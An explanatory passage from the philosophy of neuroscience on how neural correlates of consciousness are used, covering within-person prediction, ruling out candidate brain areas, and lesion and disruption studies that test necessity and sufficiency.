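The safest use of a correlate is to make predictions about one person. An experimenter who scans Ana in the morning and sorts the scans by her labels can often predict her labels in the afternoon. Ana must use her labels consistently that day, but the experimenter need not know what Ana's green is like, and Ben might use the same label for a different quale. A correlate that works within one person may not work for comparing people. In pain research, the same scans that tracked small changes in temperature within a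 person did not reveal who felt more pain.

Correlates also help rule out candidates. If Ana reports a change in her experience while activity in some brain area stays the same, that area is probably not the correlate of what changed, provided the recording was sensitive enough to detect a difference. A report of a change is stronger evidence than a denial of one, because it shows that Ana had access to the change. The area may still contribute to other kinds of experience.

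Unlike recordings, interventions can test whether an experience depends on particular brain activity. Block prefers them for this reason, since removing activity that merely accompanies or follows from an experience should not change the experience. According to Schlicht, people with damage to visual area V4 lose some or all of their colour vision, people with damage to visual area MT have trouble seeing motion, and people with damage to the fusiform face area have trouble recognising faces. These cases suggest that the areas are necessary. To show that activity in V4 is sufficient for an experience of colour, a researcher would have to produce the activity without the usual light and find that the person saw colour. Even then, the experience could also depend on the rest of the brain.

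An intervention can also have its effect on something other than the experience. Zaretskaya and colleagues found in 2010 that disrupting parietal cortex made each image last longer in binocular rivalry. The region evidently influences when perception switches between the images, but it might do so without contributing to how either image looks. Prefrontal cortex is the hardest case. If a researcher disrupts it and Ana stops reporting the striped patch, she may have stopped seeing it, or she may have seen it and been unable to say so. If the disruption is brief, the researcher can ask her once it has worn off, but her answer is informative only if she was able to form a memory of what she experienced during it.
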